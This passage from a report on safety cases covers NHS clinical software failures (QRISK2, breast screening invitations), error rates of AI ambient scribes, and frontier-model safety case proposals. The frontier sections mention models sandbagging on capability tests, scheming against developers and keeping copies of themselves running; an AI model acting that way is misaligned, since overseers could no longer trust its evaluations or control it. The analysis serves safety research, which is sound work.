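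The effect of inspection would depend on what inspectors checked. If they checked only that a safety case existed, a trust with one overworked officer and a hundred systems would have an incentive to fill in a hundred templates. Its compliance rate would reach 100% with no change to its prescribing screens. An inspector could instead pick one hazard from the log, such as the insulin overdose, and ask ward staff to show how the control works at the weekend. That would take longer and cover fewer systems. It would also require inspectors who understand both software and clinical work, and HSSIB found that some trusts cannot find enough people with both skills.

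## How errors in two NHS systems went unnoticed for years

Ward staff can show an inspector whether a second prescriber really checks an insulin order, but they cannot point out a wrong number on a screen if it looks like the correct ones. From 2009 to 2016, a calculator in software used by about 2,600 GP practices gave some patients wrong estimates of their risk of heart disease. In 2018 the government announced that up to 450,000 women had not been sent their last invitation to breast screening because of a computer fault. An independent review then found that the software had mostly worked as its designers intended.

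### The QRISK2 calculator

QRISK2 estimates a person's chance of having a heart attack or stroke in the next ten years. GPs can use it on a website or inside their patient record software. The software company TPP built it into its record system, SystmOne, where the calculator filled in its own fields from the patient's record.

The errors arose in the automatic step. GP records store diagnoses as codes, and QRISK2 used a different set of codes from SystmOne. According to TPP, as reported in Digital Health's *QRisk2 in TPP “fixed” but up to 270,000 patients affected* (2016), the tool already lacked some codes before TPP integrated it, and mistakes in matching the two sets made things worse. The calculator could therefore misread a patient's history. Geddes explained in *In full*, a letter from NHS England to GP practices in June 2016, that doctors who cleared the fields and typed in the details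 themselves got the right score, as did anyone who used the website.

A wrong score matters most near a treatment threshold, where it could leave a patient untreated or put them on a drug they did not need. NICE, which writes clinical guidance for the NHS, recommends offering statins when the ten-year risk exceeds 10% and lifestyle changes are not enough. Until 2014 the threshold was 20%.

Suppose the calculator showed 9% for a patient whose true risk was 12%. The GP would see a plausible score and might not offer a statin. A heart attack four years later would not look like a software fault either, because about nine in every hundred people with a correct score of 9% have a heart attack or stroke within ten years. To notice the error, a GP would have had to enter the same patient's details on the website and compare the two scores, and had no reason to do that when the software had already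 filled in the form.

TPP identified the errors in April 2016. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices, heard about them on 26 April and wrote to practices on 11 May, according to Management in Practice. TPP then disabled the calculator on the MHRA's instructions. But GP leaders told the magazine Pulse that pop-up messages had warned of possible inaccuracies for some months before that. In Pulse's *Practices blocked from using CV risk tool on IT system following errors*, the MHRA said it would investigate whether the tool had stayed active for too long. If the GP leaders were right, the wrong scores in the last few months were due to a slow response to a known problem rather than a failure to notice it.

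### How many patients the calculator harmed

TPP said the errors had affected 260,000 to 270,000 patients, or about 100 in each practice. NHS England gave practices a similar figure for how many patients they might need to review, so TPP's total may count those patients rather than everyone who ever received a wrong score. TPP added that the error had pushed only a "handful" of patients across a treatment threshold.

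That claim is hard to check. The new scores used each patient's current age and health, so a patient who scored 8% in 2010 and 13% in 2016 might have been misclassified or might just have grown older. For patients already taking statins, nobody could tell what their untreated risk would have been. MHRA (2016) called the overall risk to the affected patients low, and Geddes reported that the average gap between old and new scores was relatively small, although a small average can still include large errors for a few people.

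TPP funded a payment of £6.50 to practices for each affected patient they reviewed. Under NHS England's *Enhanced service specification* (2017), each practice had to declare how many patients it had assessed and how many needed a consultation. Practices did not have to report how many had had a heart attack or stroke in the meantime. There appears to be no official count of patients harmed, and the established harm is limited to wrong scores and the work of correcting them. Oskrochi and colleagues cite the case as proof that the risks of health software are real, which is fair, but the case does not establish that patients were injured.

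### The missing breast screening invitations

Breast screening in England began in 1988 and now invites women aged 50 to 70 every three years. Mobile units travel from area to area, and the software selects all women of the right age at the local GP practices. At the time of the incident, the software selected women by year of birth, so a woman received her last routine invitation in the year she turned 68, 69 or 70.

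For 25 years no national document defined what "70" meant. In November 2013 a new service specification required screening units to invite women within 36 months of their previous screening "until they reach the age of 71". Nobody changed the software, and the Independent Breast Screening Review (2018) found no sign that anyone had intended to change the policy.

A hypothetical woman born in October 1946 was registered with a practice whose patients were invited for screening every third March. In March 2014 she was 67 and received her seventh invitation, because she would turn 68 that year. In March 2017 she was 70, but the software left her out of the routine programme because she would turn 71 that year. She had already had her last screening under the old rule, but had missed one under the 2013 specification.

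A research trial called AgeX made the cause harder to find. It tested whether to extend screening to women aged 47 to 49 and 71 to 73, and its code randomly chose which of these groups to add to each batch of invitations. In January 2018, officials at Public Health England, the agency that advised on the programme, saw that women aged 69 and 70 were dropping out, and they suspected this code.

The code did contain a real flaw, but it affected few women. A screening unit might create a batch in November 2015 for appointments in December and January, and enter January 2016 as the batch date. The code subtracted 70 from 2016 and treated anyone born before 1946 as too old for the routine programme. A woman born on 15 December 1945 could then lose an appointment on 1 December 2015, when she was still 69.

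The number of women affected kept changing as officials learned more.

| Date in 2018 | Women | What the figure counted |
|---|---|---|
| March | About 206,000 | An estimate from the data of about 30% of screening centres |
| 2 May | 450,000 | The highest possible number, including women who had moved or died |
| 4 June | 195,565 | Women to whom Public Health England had written |
| Later | About 122,000 | Those left after officials removed about 74,000 included by mistake |
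| December | About 5,000 | Women who missed an invitation even under the old rule |

The other 117,000 or so had received every invitation the software was designed to send. About 55,000 of them had received their last invitation before November 2010, so the reviewers thought that a specification written in 2013 could not reasonably apply to them. The reviewers attributed the 5,000 real omissions mainly to staff errors in using two awkward computer systems and to delays in the three-year cycle.

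### Whether the invitations were a failure at all

The review considered it possible that "there was no incident". Public Health England disagreed. Its *Internal PHE investigation into the national breast screening incident of 2018* (2018) described a system failure affecting more than 120,000 women, because the specification was a written national requirement. Both investigations traced the problem to the same mismatch between the specification and the software, but they differed over which was wrong.

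The review is more persuasive on the cause, because the software was following a rule 25 years older than the sentence it was said to have broken. But a public document had said women would be screened up to 71, and the government later decided to honour that commitment. According to the University of Oxford, which runs the AgeX trial, the software has used a woman's actual birthday since September 2018. Parallel Parliament's *Independent Breast Screening Review Recommendations Debate* (2019) records that in March 2019 a minister confirmed an upper limit of 70 years and 364 days.

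Estimates of the harm also fell. The Health Secretary, Jeremy Hunt, first told Parliament that between 135 and 270 women might have had their lives shortened. AuntMinnieEurope's *Report details failings behind U.K. breast screening debacle* (2018) gave a revised maximum of 75 deaths, and Postelnicu's *IT error wrongly attributed to breast screening incident in England, review finds* reported a range of zero to 34. These are estimates rather than counts of identified women, and they are especially uncertain because there is little evidence on whether screening women over 70 saves lives, one of the questions AgeX was set up to answer.

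The announcement itself did some harm. The review estimated that officials wrongly told about 129,000 women that they might have missed their final screening. Many women who answered the review's survey said they had felt anxious, let down or angry.

### Why nobody noticed sooner

Women who were not sent an invitation had no reason to report it, because the letter about their previous screening had told them that invitations would stop at about 70. The programme's performance indicators measured coverage of women "50 to 70" without defining 70, and the women in dispute were too small a share of the total to move the annual figures. Nobody could easily check the whole country, because the screening software ran as 78 separate copies, one in each unit, and drew on 82 separate patient databases. A new system introduced in 2016 let officials see the ages of women invited across England.

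Before 2018, two organisations rightly questioned how the screening software used dates. In 2009 Temenos, which then maintained the software, queried the use of the batch date in the AgeX code. The government official responsible for the software replied by email that the date should stay, although people already knew that units entered it in different ways. In March 2017 a screening unit in the West Midlands noticed that the software used only the year of birth and so excluded some women before they turned 71. The unit asked Hitachi, which had taken over the maintenance, to make the software use full dates of birth. Hitachi investigated and confirmed that the software was working as specified.

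Hitachi's answer was correct, but it left the mismatch in place for another year. A supplier can check whether software matches its design, but someone responsible for the programme had to check whether the design still matched the policy. The three computer systems had different owners, and nobody oversaw how they worked together.

### What the NHS standards could have caught

No safety case for either system appears to be public, and the Independent Breast Screening Review does not mention one. Any link between these errors and the standards is therefore inferred from what the standards require. The timing also complicates that link, because the standards first appeared in 2009, the year of the earliest wrong QRISK2 scores and of the AgeX pilot, and the screening software dates from the late 1980s.

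A wrong score is probably the first hazard anyone would list for a risk calculator like QRISK2, but listing it would not have revealed that the score was already wrong. The requirement to verify controls is the one most likely to have revealed the error. TPP could have created test patients whose records contained each relevant code, calculated their scores in both SystmOne and the website, and compared the results. The test would have had to start from coded records, because a tester who typed in the details by hand would have got the right score every time. The duty to reassess the system after a modification would have given TPP another chance to run this comparison whenever it updated the calculator or the codes.

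Each GP practice also had a duty as a deploying organisation. Expecting 2,600 practices to audit a calculator's code tables would be unreasonable, but one practice might have found the problem for all of them by comparing the calculator's results for a few dozen patients with the website's.

Testing would have done much less for breast screening. The software would have passed any test based on its own design, as well as a test of whether it invited "women aged 50 to 70". The requirement to define the system's intended use was more likely to expose the problem. A team that had to write down exactly who should receive an invitation might have asked whether 70 meant the year a woman turned 70 or the day before her 71st birthday. But it might equally have copied "50 to 70" from the policy without questioning it, as everyone else did for 25 years.

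DCB0129 requires the manufacturer to reassess the system when it is modified. This would probably have missed the 2013 mismatch, because only a document had changed. The AgeX code, however, was a modification, and the supplier had spotted the weakness. Under the standards, the possible exclusion of a woman aged 69 would have needed an entry in the hazard log, a score and a Clinical Safety Officer's approval. That record would have been harder to dismiss than an email, and it might have led to a simple control, such as making the software reject a batch date later than the first appointment.

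### Monitoring that waits for incident reports

The monitoring rules would have been the weakest protection in both cases, because they depend mainly on somebody reporting an incident. People report a crash, an absurd dose or a missing record, but they have no reason to report a plausible risk score or a letter that never came. A manufacturer could have reviewed every incident report it received, met its duty under the standards, and learned nothing about either problem. Accurate reports can also be ineffective. The West Midlands unit's report was accurate, but it had no effect after Hitachi found that the software matched its design.

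Suppliers also have to pass reports on to the people overseeing them. In *Thursday 18th January 2018*, health minister Doyle-Price (2018) told Parliament that EMIS, another supplier of GP software, had admitted under-reporting problems with its systems to NHS Digital. Reviews by both organisations found no evidence of danger to patients, but NHS Digital had learned of the under-reporting only because EMIS disclosed it.

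Similar errors also occur outside the NHS. *Where Does Responsibility Lie?*, a legal study of flawed clinical software, quotes a 2016 analysis by Wright and others, which found signs that malfunctions in decision-support tools are widespread and that existing checks fail to catch them before they reach users. *Agile Acceptance Test–Driven Development of Clinical Decision Support Advisories* notes that a missing alert can stay undetected for a long time. It lists changes to data codes and terminologies among the common causes, and the QRISK2 error was closely related to these.

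Health services can also look for errors without waiting for complaints. After the English announcement, Scotland's screening service audited its own records and found 1,762 women who had not received their final invitation, because small delays had built up over several years. Statistical monitoring can also help. *Unsupervised anomaly detection of implausible electronic health records* describes a comparison of six methods for spotting unusual patterns, all of which detected known malfunctions in four decision-support systems. However, methods that look for a sudden change would have struggled with QRISK2 if its scores had been wrong since the day TPP installed it, because there would have been no earlier correct scores to compare them with.

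A regular check against an independent source would have avoided that problem. TPP could have recalculated a sample of scores on the QRISK2 website every month. The screening programme could have listed every woman who turned 71 without an invitation in the previous three years, at least from 2016, when it had national data. That list would have contained thousands of women whom the software had handled as designed, and officials would have had to decide what "70" meant before they could say whether any of them had missed a screening.

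## Language models that write clinical notes under the NHS standards

The wrong QRISK2 scores went unnoticed because they looked like correct ones. Language models raise the same problem because they write fluently whether or not the content is right. Hospitals and GP practices in England already use them in ambient scribes, products that listen to a consultation and draft the clinical note. DCB0129 and DCB0160 apply to these products, so scribes show how NHS safety cases address general-purpose models.

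### How a scribe turns a conversation into a note

An ambient scribe records the doctor and the patient, and speech recognition software transcribes the recording. A language model then writes a note from the transcript, following a template and written instructions called a prompt. The doctor reads the draft, corrects it and saves it to the patient's record. Some scribes also write referral letters, suggest clinical codes or propose follow-up tasks, according to the second version of NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products*. The MHRA's *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026) notes that scribes increasingly run on powerful general-purpose models.

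A tester can compare a transcript with the words people spoke. A note is harder to test because two good doctors would write different notes about the same patient. *For the record*, a review of the technology in dentistry and wider healthcare, points out that writing a note requires judgement about what is relevant and what can safely be left out.

The model can also do far more than the product is intended to do. A manufacturer may define the intended use as drafting notes, but a doctor who types an extra instruction might get a suggested diagnosis. NHS England warns that this can happen even when the user does not intend it, and expects suppliers to build in safeguards.

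### Four hazards

Suppose a patient tells her GP that penicillin once gave her a severe rash, that she takes 6 units of insulin at night and that her brother has epilepsy.

The scribe might write that the GP advised her to stop the insulin, even though nobody said this. The usual control is a prompt that tells the model not to add anything that isn't in the transcript. Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues tested prompts with this instruction in capital letters, and the model still invented content (*A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, 2025). A second model can check the draft, but it may miss the error or add one of its own.

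The scribe might instead leave out the penicillin reaction. A template can require a line for allergies, with "not mentioned" if the transcript contains nothing about them, but this prevents only the omissions its designer anticipated. The scribe can also fill in the line incorrectly. In *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations*, a study of simulated medication histories, a scribe recorded a prawn allergy as "nil known". A blank would have been safer, because it might have prompted the next clinician to ask.

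The note might record the brother's epilepsy as the patient's. Software can label who spoke each sentence, but a correct label would not prevent this mistake, because it was the patient who mentioned the brother's epilepsy. A cardiology clinic described in *Transforming Cardiology with AI* caught a draft that contained the line "Advice: continue chemotherapy" after a patient had talked about their cancer treatment. In the cardiologist's note, that line would have read as the cardiologist's advice.

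Clinicians are supposed to catch these errors when they review the draft, but a doctor who has approved fifty good drafts may barely read the next one. This tendency is called automation bias. The usual controls are training and reminders, which are both weak. The MHRA ranks warnings as the lowest level of risk reduction and expects manufacturers to reduce risks through design first.

### Clinician review as a control

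NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), a joint letter with the MHRA to NHS leaders, states that users remain responsible for checking and approving whatever a scribe produces. Clinicians in *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* likewise considered their scribe safe as long as someone checked each note before submitting it.

Doctors reviewing a draft note can spot an invented sentence more easily than an omission, which they can notice only by remembering what the patient said. Reading the whole transcript would help, but it could take longer than writing the note. If one draft in 25 contained an error that could change treatment, and doctors caught nine out of ten of these, a practice with 1,000 consultations a week would still file four notes with such errors in that time.

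How a manufacturer treats doctors' review of the drafts can decide the outcome of its risk assessment. If the manufacturer counts review as an existing control, as a team might count a pharmacist's check, it may never have to verify that review works. If it passes the control to the hospital, the hospital has to assess whether its doctors have time to read the drafts properly.

A hospital could test the control by planting known errors in practice drafts and counting how many its doctors find. Counting doctors' edits in daily use is easier, but fewer edits could mean either that the drafts are better or that doctors have stopped reading them.

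### Measured error rates

Asgari and colleagues ran 18 experiments, each with 25 notes, mostly on transcripts of mock GP consultations. They used a 2023 version of OpenAI's GPT-4, several generations behind the models of late 2026, and changed the prompt or the sequence of steps between experiments. Two doctors from a group of 50 compared each note with its transcript sentence by sentence, and a senior clinician settled disagreements. They counted an error as major if, left uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

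Of the 12,999 sentences in the notes, 191 (1.47%) were hallucinations, meaning the transcript did not support them, and 84 of these were major. The notes also omitted 1,712 of the 49,590 transcript sentences (3.45%), and 286 of these omissions were major. The percentages look small partly because they are calculated per sentence. On average, there was about one major hallucination for every five notes and nearly two major omissions for every three. About 30% of the hallucinations were negations, which reversed a relevant fact. Major hallucinations were most common in the plan, where the next clinician looks for instructions.

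These averages combine good configurations with bad ones. Each row below covers 25 notes.

| Configuration | Major hallucinations | Major omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Structured prompt (experiment 3) | 4 | 24 |
| Model lists the facts first, then writes the note (experiment 5) | 25 | 47 |
| Structured prompt with stricter style rules (experiment 8) | 1 | 10 |
| Output in fixed data fields, with style rules (experiment 11) | 2 | 0 |

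Listing the facts first produced six times as many major hallucinations as the structured prompt alone, even though it sounds like a precaution. A manufacturer would have discovered this only by testing it.

The best results are less certain than they look. Finding no major omissions in 25 notes is statistically compatible with major omissions in up to about 11% of notes. The researchers also refined their prompts on the same set of consultations, so the final prompts may do worse on new consultations.

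The researchers conclude that their best configurations made fewer errors than earlier studies had found in notes written by people. In their own comparison, however, clinicians' notes had slightly more hallucinations than the model's but fewer omissions. All the researchers worked for Tortus, which sells a scribe to the NHS. They disclose this in the paper but declare no competing interests.

They scored the errors with NHS Digital's severity and likelihood classes, but gave the likelihood classes numbers, which the NHS scale lacks. "Very low" meant under 1% and "Very high" over 90%. These numbers measure how often an error occurs, not how often it harms a patient. Habli and colleagues had found NHS teams confusing the two. Twenty-five notes are also far too few to establish a rate below 1%, which would take about 300 notes in a row without an error.

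Newer studies suggest that error rates depend heavily on the product and the task. The scribe in *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations*, which used a camera as well as a microphone, got 46 of 2,160 data points wrong (2%). Of these errors, 36 were incorrect entries and 10 were omissions, whereas omissions greatly outnumbered hallucinations in the GPT-4 experiments. A hospital therefore cannot rely on an error rate measured for a different scribe.

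### Assessing a model that another company built

Clause 2.5 of DCB0129 requires a manufacturer to assess the third-party products it builds into its system, which for a scribe include the language model. This is manageable for a component such as a drug database, whose entries the manufacturer can inspect. A company that rents a language model has only what the developer chooses to publish, which may not include the training data, the full test results or the timing of updates. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* concludes that independent evaluators have to rely on measurements of the output because these models are proprietary.

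The manufacturer can still collect a good deal of evidence from the output. It can assemble a set of consultations whose important facts it already knows, including patients with strong accents or speech impairments, and count the errors in the resulting notes. This can be inexpensive. Asgari and colleagues paid doctors £5 a note, and at that rate two reviewers for 300 notes would cost about £3,000, plus a senior clinician's time to settle disagreements.

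The results apply only to the model version tested. *Feasibility of Tailoring Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Ambient Scribes for Intensive Care Unit Rounds* found that different models produced different notes from the same prompt. Replacing the model is therefore a modification that should trigger a new assessment under DCB0129, even if the doctor's screen looks the same. Asgari and colleagues used a dated version of GPT-4, with settings that reduce random variation. A manufacturer can do the same where the developer offers dated versions, and repeat its tests before moving to a new one. It also needs a contract that requires the developer to give notice of changes, which a small manufacturer may struggle to get from a large developer.

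Evidence from real use can fill some of the gaps. In the two-month pilot described in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, 31 physicians used a scribe for 7,545 notes and rated 356 of them. They checked these for accidental inclusions, omissions, hallucinations and bias, and scored how much harm each error could do if nobody corrected it. A manufacturer and a hospital could continue this kind of sampling for as long as the scribe is in use.

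None of this explains why a model makes a particular error, so the manufacturer cannot be confident that it has removed the cause. Output tests can support a claim that major errors are rare in consultations like those sampled, but they give much less support for that claim in other kinds of consultation, such as one with an interpreter and two relatives in the room.

NHS England tells boards that their contracts should let them monitor performance and manage changes, "including at AI model update milestones". But a hospital usually contracts with the scribe's manufacturer rather than the model's developer, and the manufacturer can warn the hospital of an update only if the developer has warned it first.

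### NHS guidance, the 2025 warning and the supplier register

NHS England published its first guidance on scribes on 27 April 2025, according to the version history in its *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* (2025). Six weeks later, its national chief clinical information officer, Alec Price-Forbes, warned in a letter quoted by Newsio (2025) that non-compliant products were "still being widely used in clinical practice". Patient Safety Learning's *NHSE orders trusts to halt ‘safety risk’ AI projects* reports that he told NHS bodies in the letter to "pause, reject or stop engagement" with suppliers that did not meet the standards. Hospitals and practices had adopted scribes faster than anyone checked them, much as they had with older software.

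Price-Forbes described the register that followed as a "tactical response" (Digital Health News, *NHSE to launch national ambient voice technologies registry*). The register opened in January 2026 with 19 suppliers (HTN, *NHS England lists 19 suppliers meeting criteria for ambient voice registry*, 2026) and had 30 by 8 October (NHS England, *Ambient Voice Technology Self-Certified Supplier Registry*).

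NHS organisations can read the evidence that listed suppliers have submitted, which partly provides the shared database that Oskrochi and colleagues wanted. But suppliers certify themselves, and NHS England makes only preliminary checks that submissions are complete. It does not endorse any of the products. Each hospital or practice still decides whether a scribe is safe enough to use.

Hospitals also lack official examples to work from. In the second version of its guidance, NHS England promised templates for hazard logs and safety cases in early 2026. By July, NHS England's *Adopting ambient scribing products in health and care settings* was promising example documents during 2026 and 2027.

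Until 29 July 2026, a supplier needed at least Class I medical device registration, the lowest class, to join the register. The MHRA then decided that a scribe is not a medical device if its manufacturer intends it only to transcribe, summarise, draft letters or suggest codes for a clinician to review. A scribe that suggests diagnoses, or that orders tests without a clinician's approval, is still a medical device.

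In *Ambient voice technology regulation* (2026), the industry body techUK welcomed the clarity. But in *RCP expresses concern over MHRA decision*, the Royal College of Physicians argued that a model makes judgements about relevance when it summarises, and that responsibility for its errors would now fall more heavily on clinicians and trusts. It also objected that two similar products could face different rules because of their marketing. The MHRA's examples confirm this, since a scribe that only summarises becomes a medical device if its manufacturer advertises that it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning".

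The change removes less outside scrutiny than it might seem to, because Class I devices do not need certification by an independent body. But manufacturers of medical devices must monitor their products after sale and report serious incidents to the MHRA. For a scribe outside those rules, assurance of safety depends more on the NHS safety cases. Bird & Bird's *Ambient scribing in the NHS*, a law firm's summary of the July guidance, confirms that both standards apply whether or not a scribe is a medical device. Hospitals still need only have regard to them. The MHRA's examples of exempt scribes also rely on a clinician checking the output, but the exemption does not require evidence that clinicians do this well.

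### Whether the standards assume predictable software

Khozam, an electronic prescribing pharmacist in London, argues in *We need to act fast to close the NHS AI safety gap* (2025) that the standards were "built for predictable, fixed-logic software". Khozam thinks they assume that a system behaves consistently, that testing reveals every risk and that a system in use behaves as it did in tests. NHS England itself makes a more limited criticism, that the standards do not adequately address AI.

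The basic process works better for unpredictable software than Khozam suggests. A hazard log can cover a system that gives different answers to the same input, because likelihood is a judgement about probability. NHS safety cases have always had to allow for doctors and nurses who behave differently from one day to the next.

Evidence of safety is harder to obtain for a scribe than for a prescribing system. A tester who sees a prescribing system block an order for 60 units of insulin can reasonably expect it to block the next one. A scribe that summarises a conversation correctly may get the same conversation wrong on another attempt, so its manufacturer has to estimate an error rate from a large enough sample. The standards give little guidance on how large that sample should be or what error rate is acceptable. Manufacturers must also reassess modifications, which they can do only if they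 know when their product has changed.

Khozam proposes that suppliers run tests designed to provoke failures, such as missing a new medicine, and put the results in the safety case. Hospitals would keep the scribe's outputs for a set period, review them for gradual changes and have a manual system ready. These measures are sensible and could fit within the existing clauses on verification and monitoring. More speculatively, a tool might learn to omit details because shorter summaries speed up review. Khozam gives no example of this, and it would happen only if someone trained the model on feedback that favoured quicker review.

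Other researchers have also tried to add methods to the existing process rather than replace it. *Safety principles for medical summarization using generative AI* (Obika, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) proposes combining existing standards with new techniques for language models. *Evaluating Patient Safety Risks in Generative AI* (Bednarczyk, Zaghir and colleagues, 2026) adapts an engineering method that lists the ways something can fail and ranks them by severity.

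*Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety* (Gigiu, 2025) makes the most detailed proposal for the two NHS standards. Gigiu, a nurse and independent researcher, wants safety documents to include evidence of how a model reaches its outputs. The framework adds checkpoints at hazard identification, validation, clinical evaluation, risk control and monitoring after release. For example, the hazard log for a sepsis warning system could rank the measurements that most influence its alerts. If the time of day ranked above the patient's temperature, the team would have a hazard to investigate. Gigiu illustrates the framework with a simulated sepsis system, but no hospital trial has tested the framework.

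The framework is better suited to a sepsis alarm than to software that writes clinical notes. For language models, Gigiu suggests displaying which words the model gave most weight to, or summarising its reasoning. A manufacturer that rents its model may be unable to see this weighting, and the summary may not reflect how the model produced the note. Comparing each sentence of the note with the transcript is more direct and doesn't require access to the model's internals.

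## Safety cases proposed for frontier models and the objections of safety engineers

The manufacturer of an AI scribe knows what a note is for, so it can check the note against the transcript. The developer of the underlying language model has no equivalent check, because customers use the model in ways nobody planned. Researchers who proposed safety cases for frontier models therefore started from what a model can do, regardless of who uses it. Some safety engineers think this approach omits much of what makes a safety case useful, and some AI researchers think safety cases are the wrong thing to ask for.

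### The proposals of 2024

An early and influential proposal, *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024), would require a developer to show that the probability of its systems causing a catastrophe during a fixed period of use was below an agreed limit, such as 0.1%. The developer would first describe everything it planned to deploy, including the staff and software that monitor the model, and list the outcomes it had to prevent. It would then justify its assumptions about the setting, for example that nobody could steal the model. Finally, it would work out how each part of the system could cause one of those outcomes, alone or together with other parts.

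Clymer and colleagues explain the arguments available to a developer by asking why a robber will not steal a diamond. The robber may be an infant who cannot yet walk (inability), may be in jail (control), or may be someone who does not steal (trustworthiness). Or the head of a security firm may vouch that the diamond is safe, as a credible AI adviser might for a model (deference). They expected developers to turn to these arguments in roughly that order as models became more capable.

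In an inability argument, a developer claims that a model is safe because tests show it cannot perform a dangerous task, even with every safeguard removed. Clymer and colleagues rated this kind of argument practical and potentially strong, but unlikely to last. A system that could automate half of all cognitive work would probably also have some dangerous abilities, such as earning enough money online to keep copies of itself running.

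*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) examined how companies and regulators would use a safety case. The developer would write it, a separate reviewer would check it, and a board or regulator would then decide. Some developers already had safety frameworks, which are company policies that set out which capabilities call for extra safeguards. A safety case must also explain why a model that stays below the company's thresholds is safe enough.

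They illustrated this with an imaginary model open to anyone with a free online account. Its safety case had to show that the model had less than a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event that killed 1,000 or more people. The case allowed for a year of improvements in prompting and supporting software, and the developer would need a new case once improvements exceeded that allowance. Such precise limits give a reviewer something to check, but nobody knew how to show by testing that a language model's risk was that low. For this reason, a more detailed template that two of the same researchers helped write avoided numerical thresholds.

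### An inability argument from the top claim to the test results

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out how a developer could argue that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk of cyberattacks. The paper came from researchers at the research organisation GovAI and the UK government's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). Its template breaks a broad claim into narrower ones until test results can support them.

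| Step | Claim | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Whole model | The model poses no unacceptable risk | Separate safety cases for cyberattacks, weapons, loss of control and other dangers |
| Cyber risk | The model poses no unacceptable cyber risk | Tests for familiar kinds of attack; monitoring for new kinds |
| Risk model | The model cannot raise a technical non-expert to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice in attacking critical national infrastructure | Earlier research, expert advice, consultation with government |
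| Proxy tasks | The model cannot bring the non-expert up to the apprentice's score on two sets of exercises | Experiments and expert judgement on how well the exercises represent real attacks |
| Test result | The model stayed below that score in each type of test | The scores, with independent review |
| Full effort | The testers brought out everything the model can do | Extra training, the best available tools, records of each attempt |

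A risk model here describes who attacks what, and how. The template defines a technical non-expert as someone like a data analyst, with up to $1,000 and several weeks to spend, and a cybersecurity apprentice as someone with one to three years of professional experience. Goemans and colleagues start with the least sophisticated attacks that could do serious harm, reasoning that a model that cannot help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones.

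Testers cannot let a model attack a real power station, so they use proxy tasks, which are safe exercises meant to predict how it would perform in a real attack. In each task, a person or a model searches a target system for a hidden string of characters. One set of tasks tests whether the model can find weaknesses, and the other tests whether it can exploit them.

Suppose, with invented figures, that non-experts with internet access solve 10 of 50 exercises and apprentices solve 20. If non-experts using the model solve 14, it has helped them but not raised them to the apprentices' level, so the claim holds with a margin of six exercises. Testers would also run the model as an agent that attempts the exercises by itself, because an attacker with some skill could do the same.

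### Where the argument could fail

Goemans and colleagues attach possible failures, which they call defeaters, to individual steps of a safety case's argument. For example, commercial pressure could lead testers to pick exercises the model does badly on. Volunteers in an experiment may try less hard than real attackers, which would make the model look less helpful than it is.

The hardest claim to support is that the testers brought out everything the model can do. After release, a user might connect the model to better tools and get it to solve 21 exercises, and the safety case would then be wrong even though the model had not changed. Testers can reduce this risk by training the model on solved examples and giving it the best tools they know of, but a hostile state may have private data that would train it better. A model might also deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging.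 Goemans and colleagues thought the models of 2024 were very unlikely to be capable of this.

Developers cannot test for new kinds of attack in advance, so the template relies on the developer to notice them after release, revise the safety case and, if necessary, take the model offline. Harm could spread before the developer reacts, and a developer would be reluctant to switch off a profitable product. A developer that has published the model for anyone to download cannot withdraw it.

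The template also treats each claim as either true or false, though developers would be more confident in some claims than in others. If a case depended on twelve independent claims and the developer was 95% sure of each, the chance that all twelve were true would be about 54%. Goemans and colleagues suggest assigning probabilities to claims in future work. They also acknowledge that their method does not cover models that let the same attackers strike more often or on a larger scale.

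Their reasoning about easy attacks is also open to doubt. A model can fail an exercise that a student would pass and still pass one that a professional would fail, so failure on the easy risk models is weaker evidence that it can't carry out harder attacks than it would be for a person.

The template states its assumption that the list of dangers is complete, which the NHS argument leaves out of its diagram. Goemans and colleagues call uncertainty about completeness perhaps the core challenge for frontier safety cases. Stating the assumption lets a reviewer ask what supports it, though it does not make the assumption true. A more immediate limit is that the argument works only for models that fail the tests. The strongest models of late 2026 are far more capable than those of 2024, so their developers would probably have to argue from safeguards instead.

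### What researchers built next

The AI Security Institute made safety cases a research programme in 2024, and other groups followed. Feakins and colleagues list 13 documents from 2024 and 2025, including company policies. Some sketch arguments that a model is not scheming (secretly pursuing aims its developer would reject). Others argue that safeguards against misuse are good enough, or that training models to debate each other could make them trustworthy. None of the listed research had been formally peer reviewed.

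Most of these arguments concerned hypothetical models. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes one team's move to models already in use. The team had worked on safety cases for more than two years and had written detailed ones for imaginary future models. Its focus changed "quite dramatically" when it had to establish what security and evidence actually existed. Hospital teams in Safer Clinical Systems had a similar experience when they mapped how their colleagues really worked.

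### Safe at release or safe by design

Feakins and colleagues mainly object that the safety argument begins too late. In the frontier proposals, they argue, a developer builds a model, tests it, finds nothing bad enough to stop the release and calls the result a safety case. They contrast this with aircraft engines. Engineers fire birds at an engine before approving it, but these tests are one step among many, and the engine is safe to use because of decisions they made throughout its design.

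A safety case in their sense would start before training, when managers would consider whether a new design might make the model's reasoning harder to read, and engineers would decide what to leave out of the training data and record why. It would then cover testing, monitoring for as long as anyone used the model, and retirement. One of the three, Ibrahim Habli, also led the 2018 study of NHS safety cases, which found that organisations often left risk analysis until late in a project.

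They also criticise how AI researchers use the borrowed methods. The cyber template, for instance, links evidence directly to the claim about new kinds of attack, without an argument for why the evidence supports it. A monitoring plan is evidence that the developer will be watching, but the safety case still needs an argument that watching would catch an attack in time. They also fault AI Security Institute researchers for proposing a separate safety case for the first stage of training, because decisions at one stage affect the risks at another.

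Feakins and colleagues also object to a suggestion by Clymer and colleagues that regulators turn safety arguments into fixed standards where they can. They argue that safety cases exist to avoid fixed rules. This is too strong, since in the regimes Wilkinson described, an accepted safety case became binding on the operator who wrote it. But those rules came from the analysis of one installation, and a standard for every AI company would not be based on an analysis of each company's own systems.

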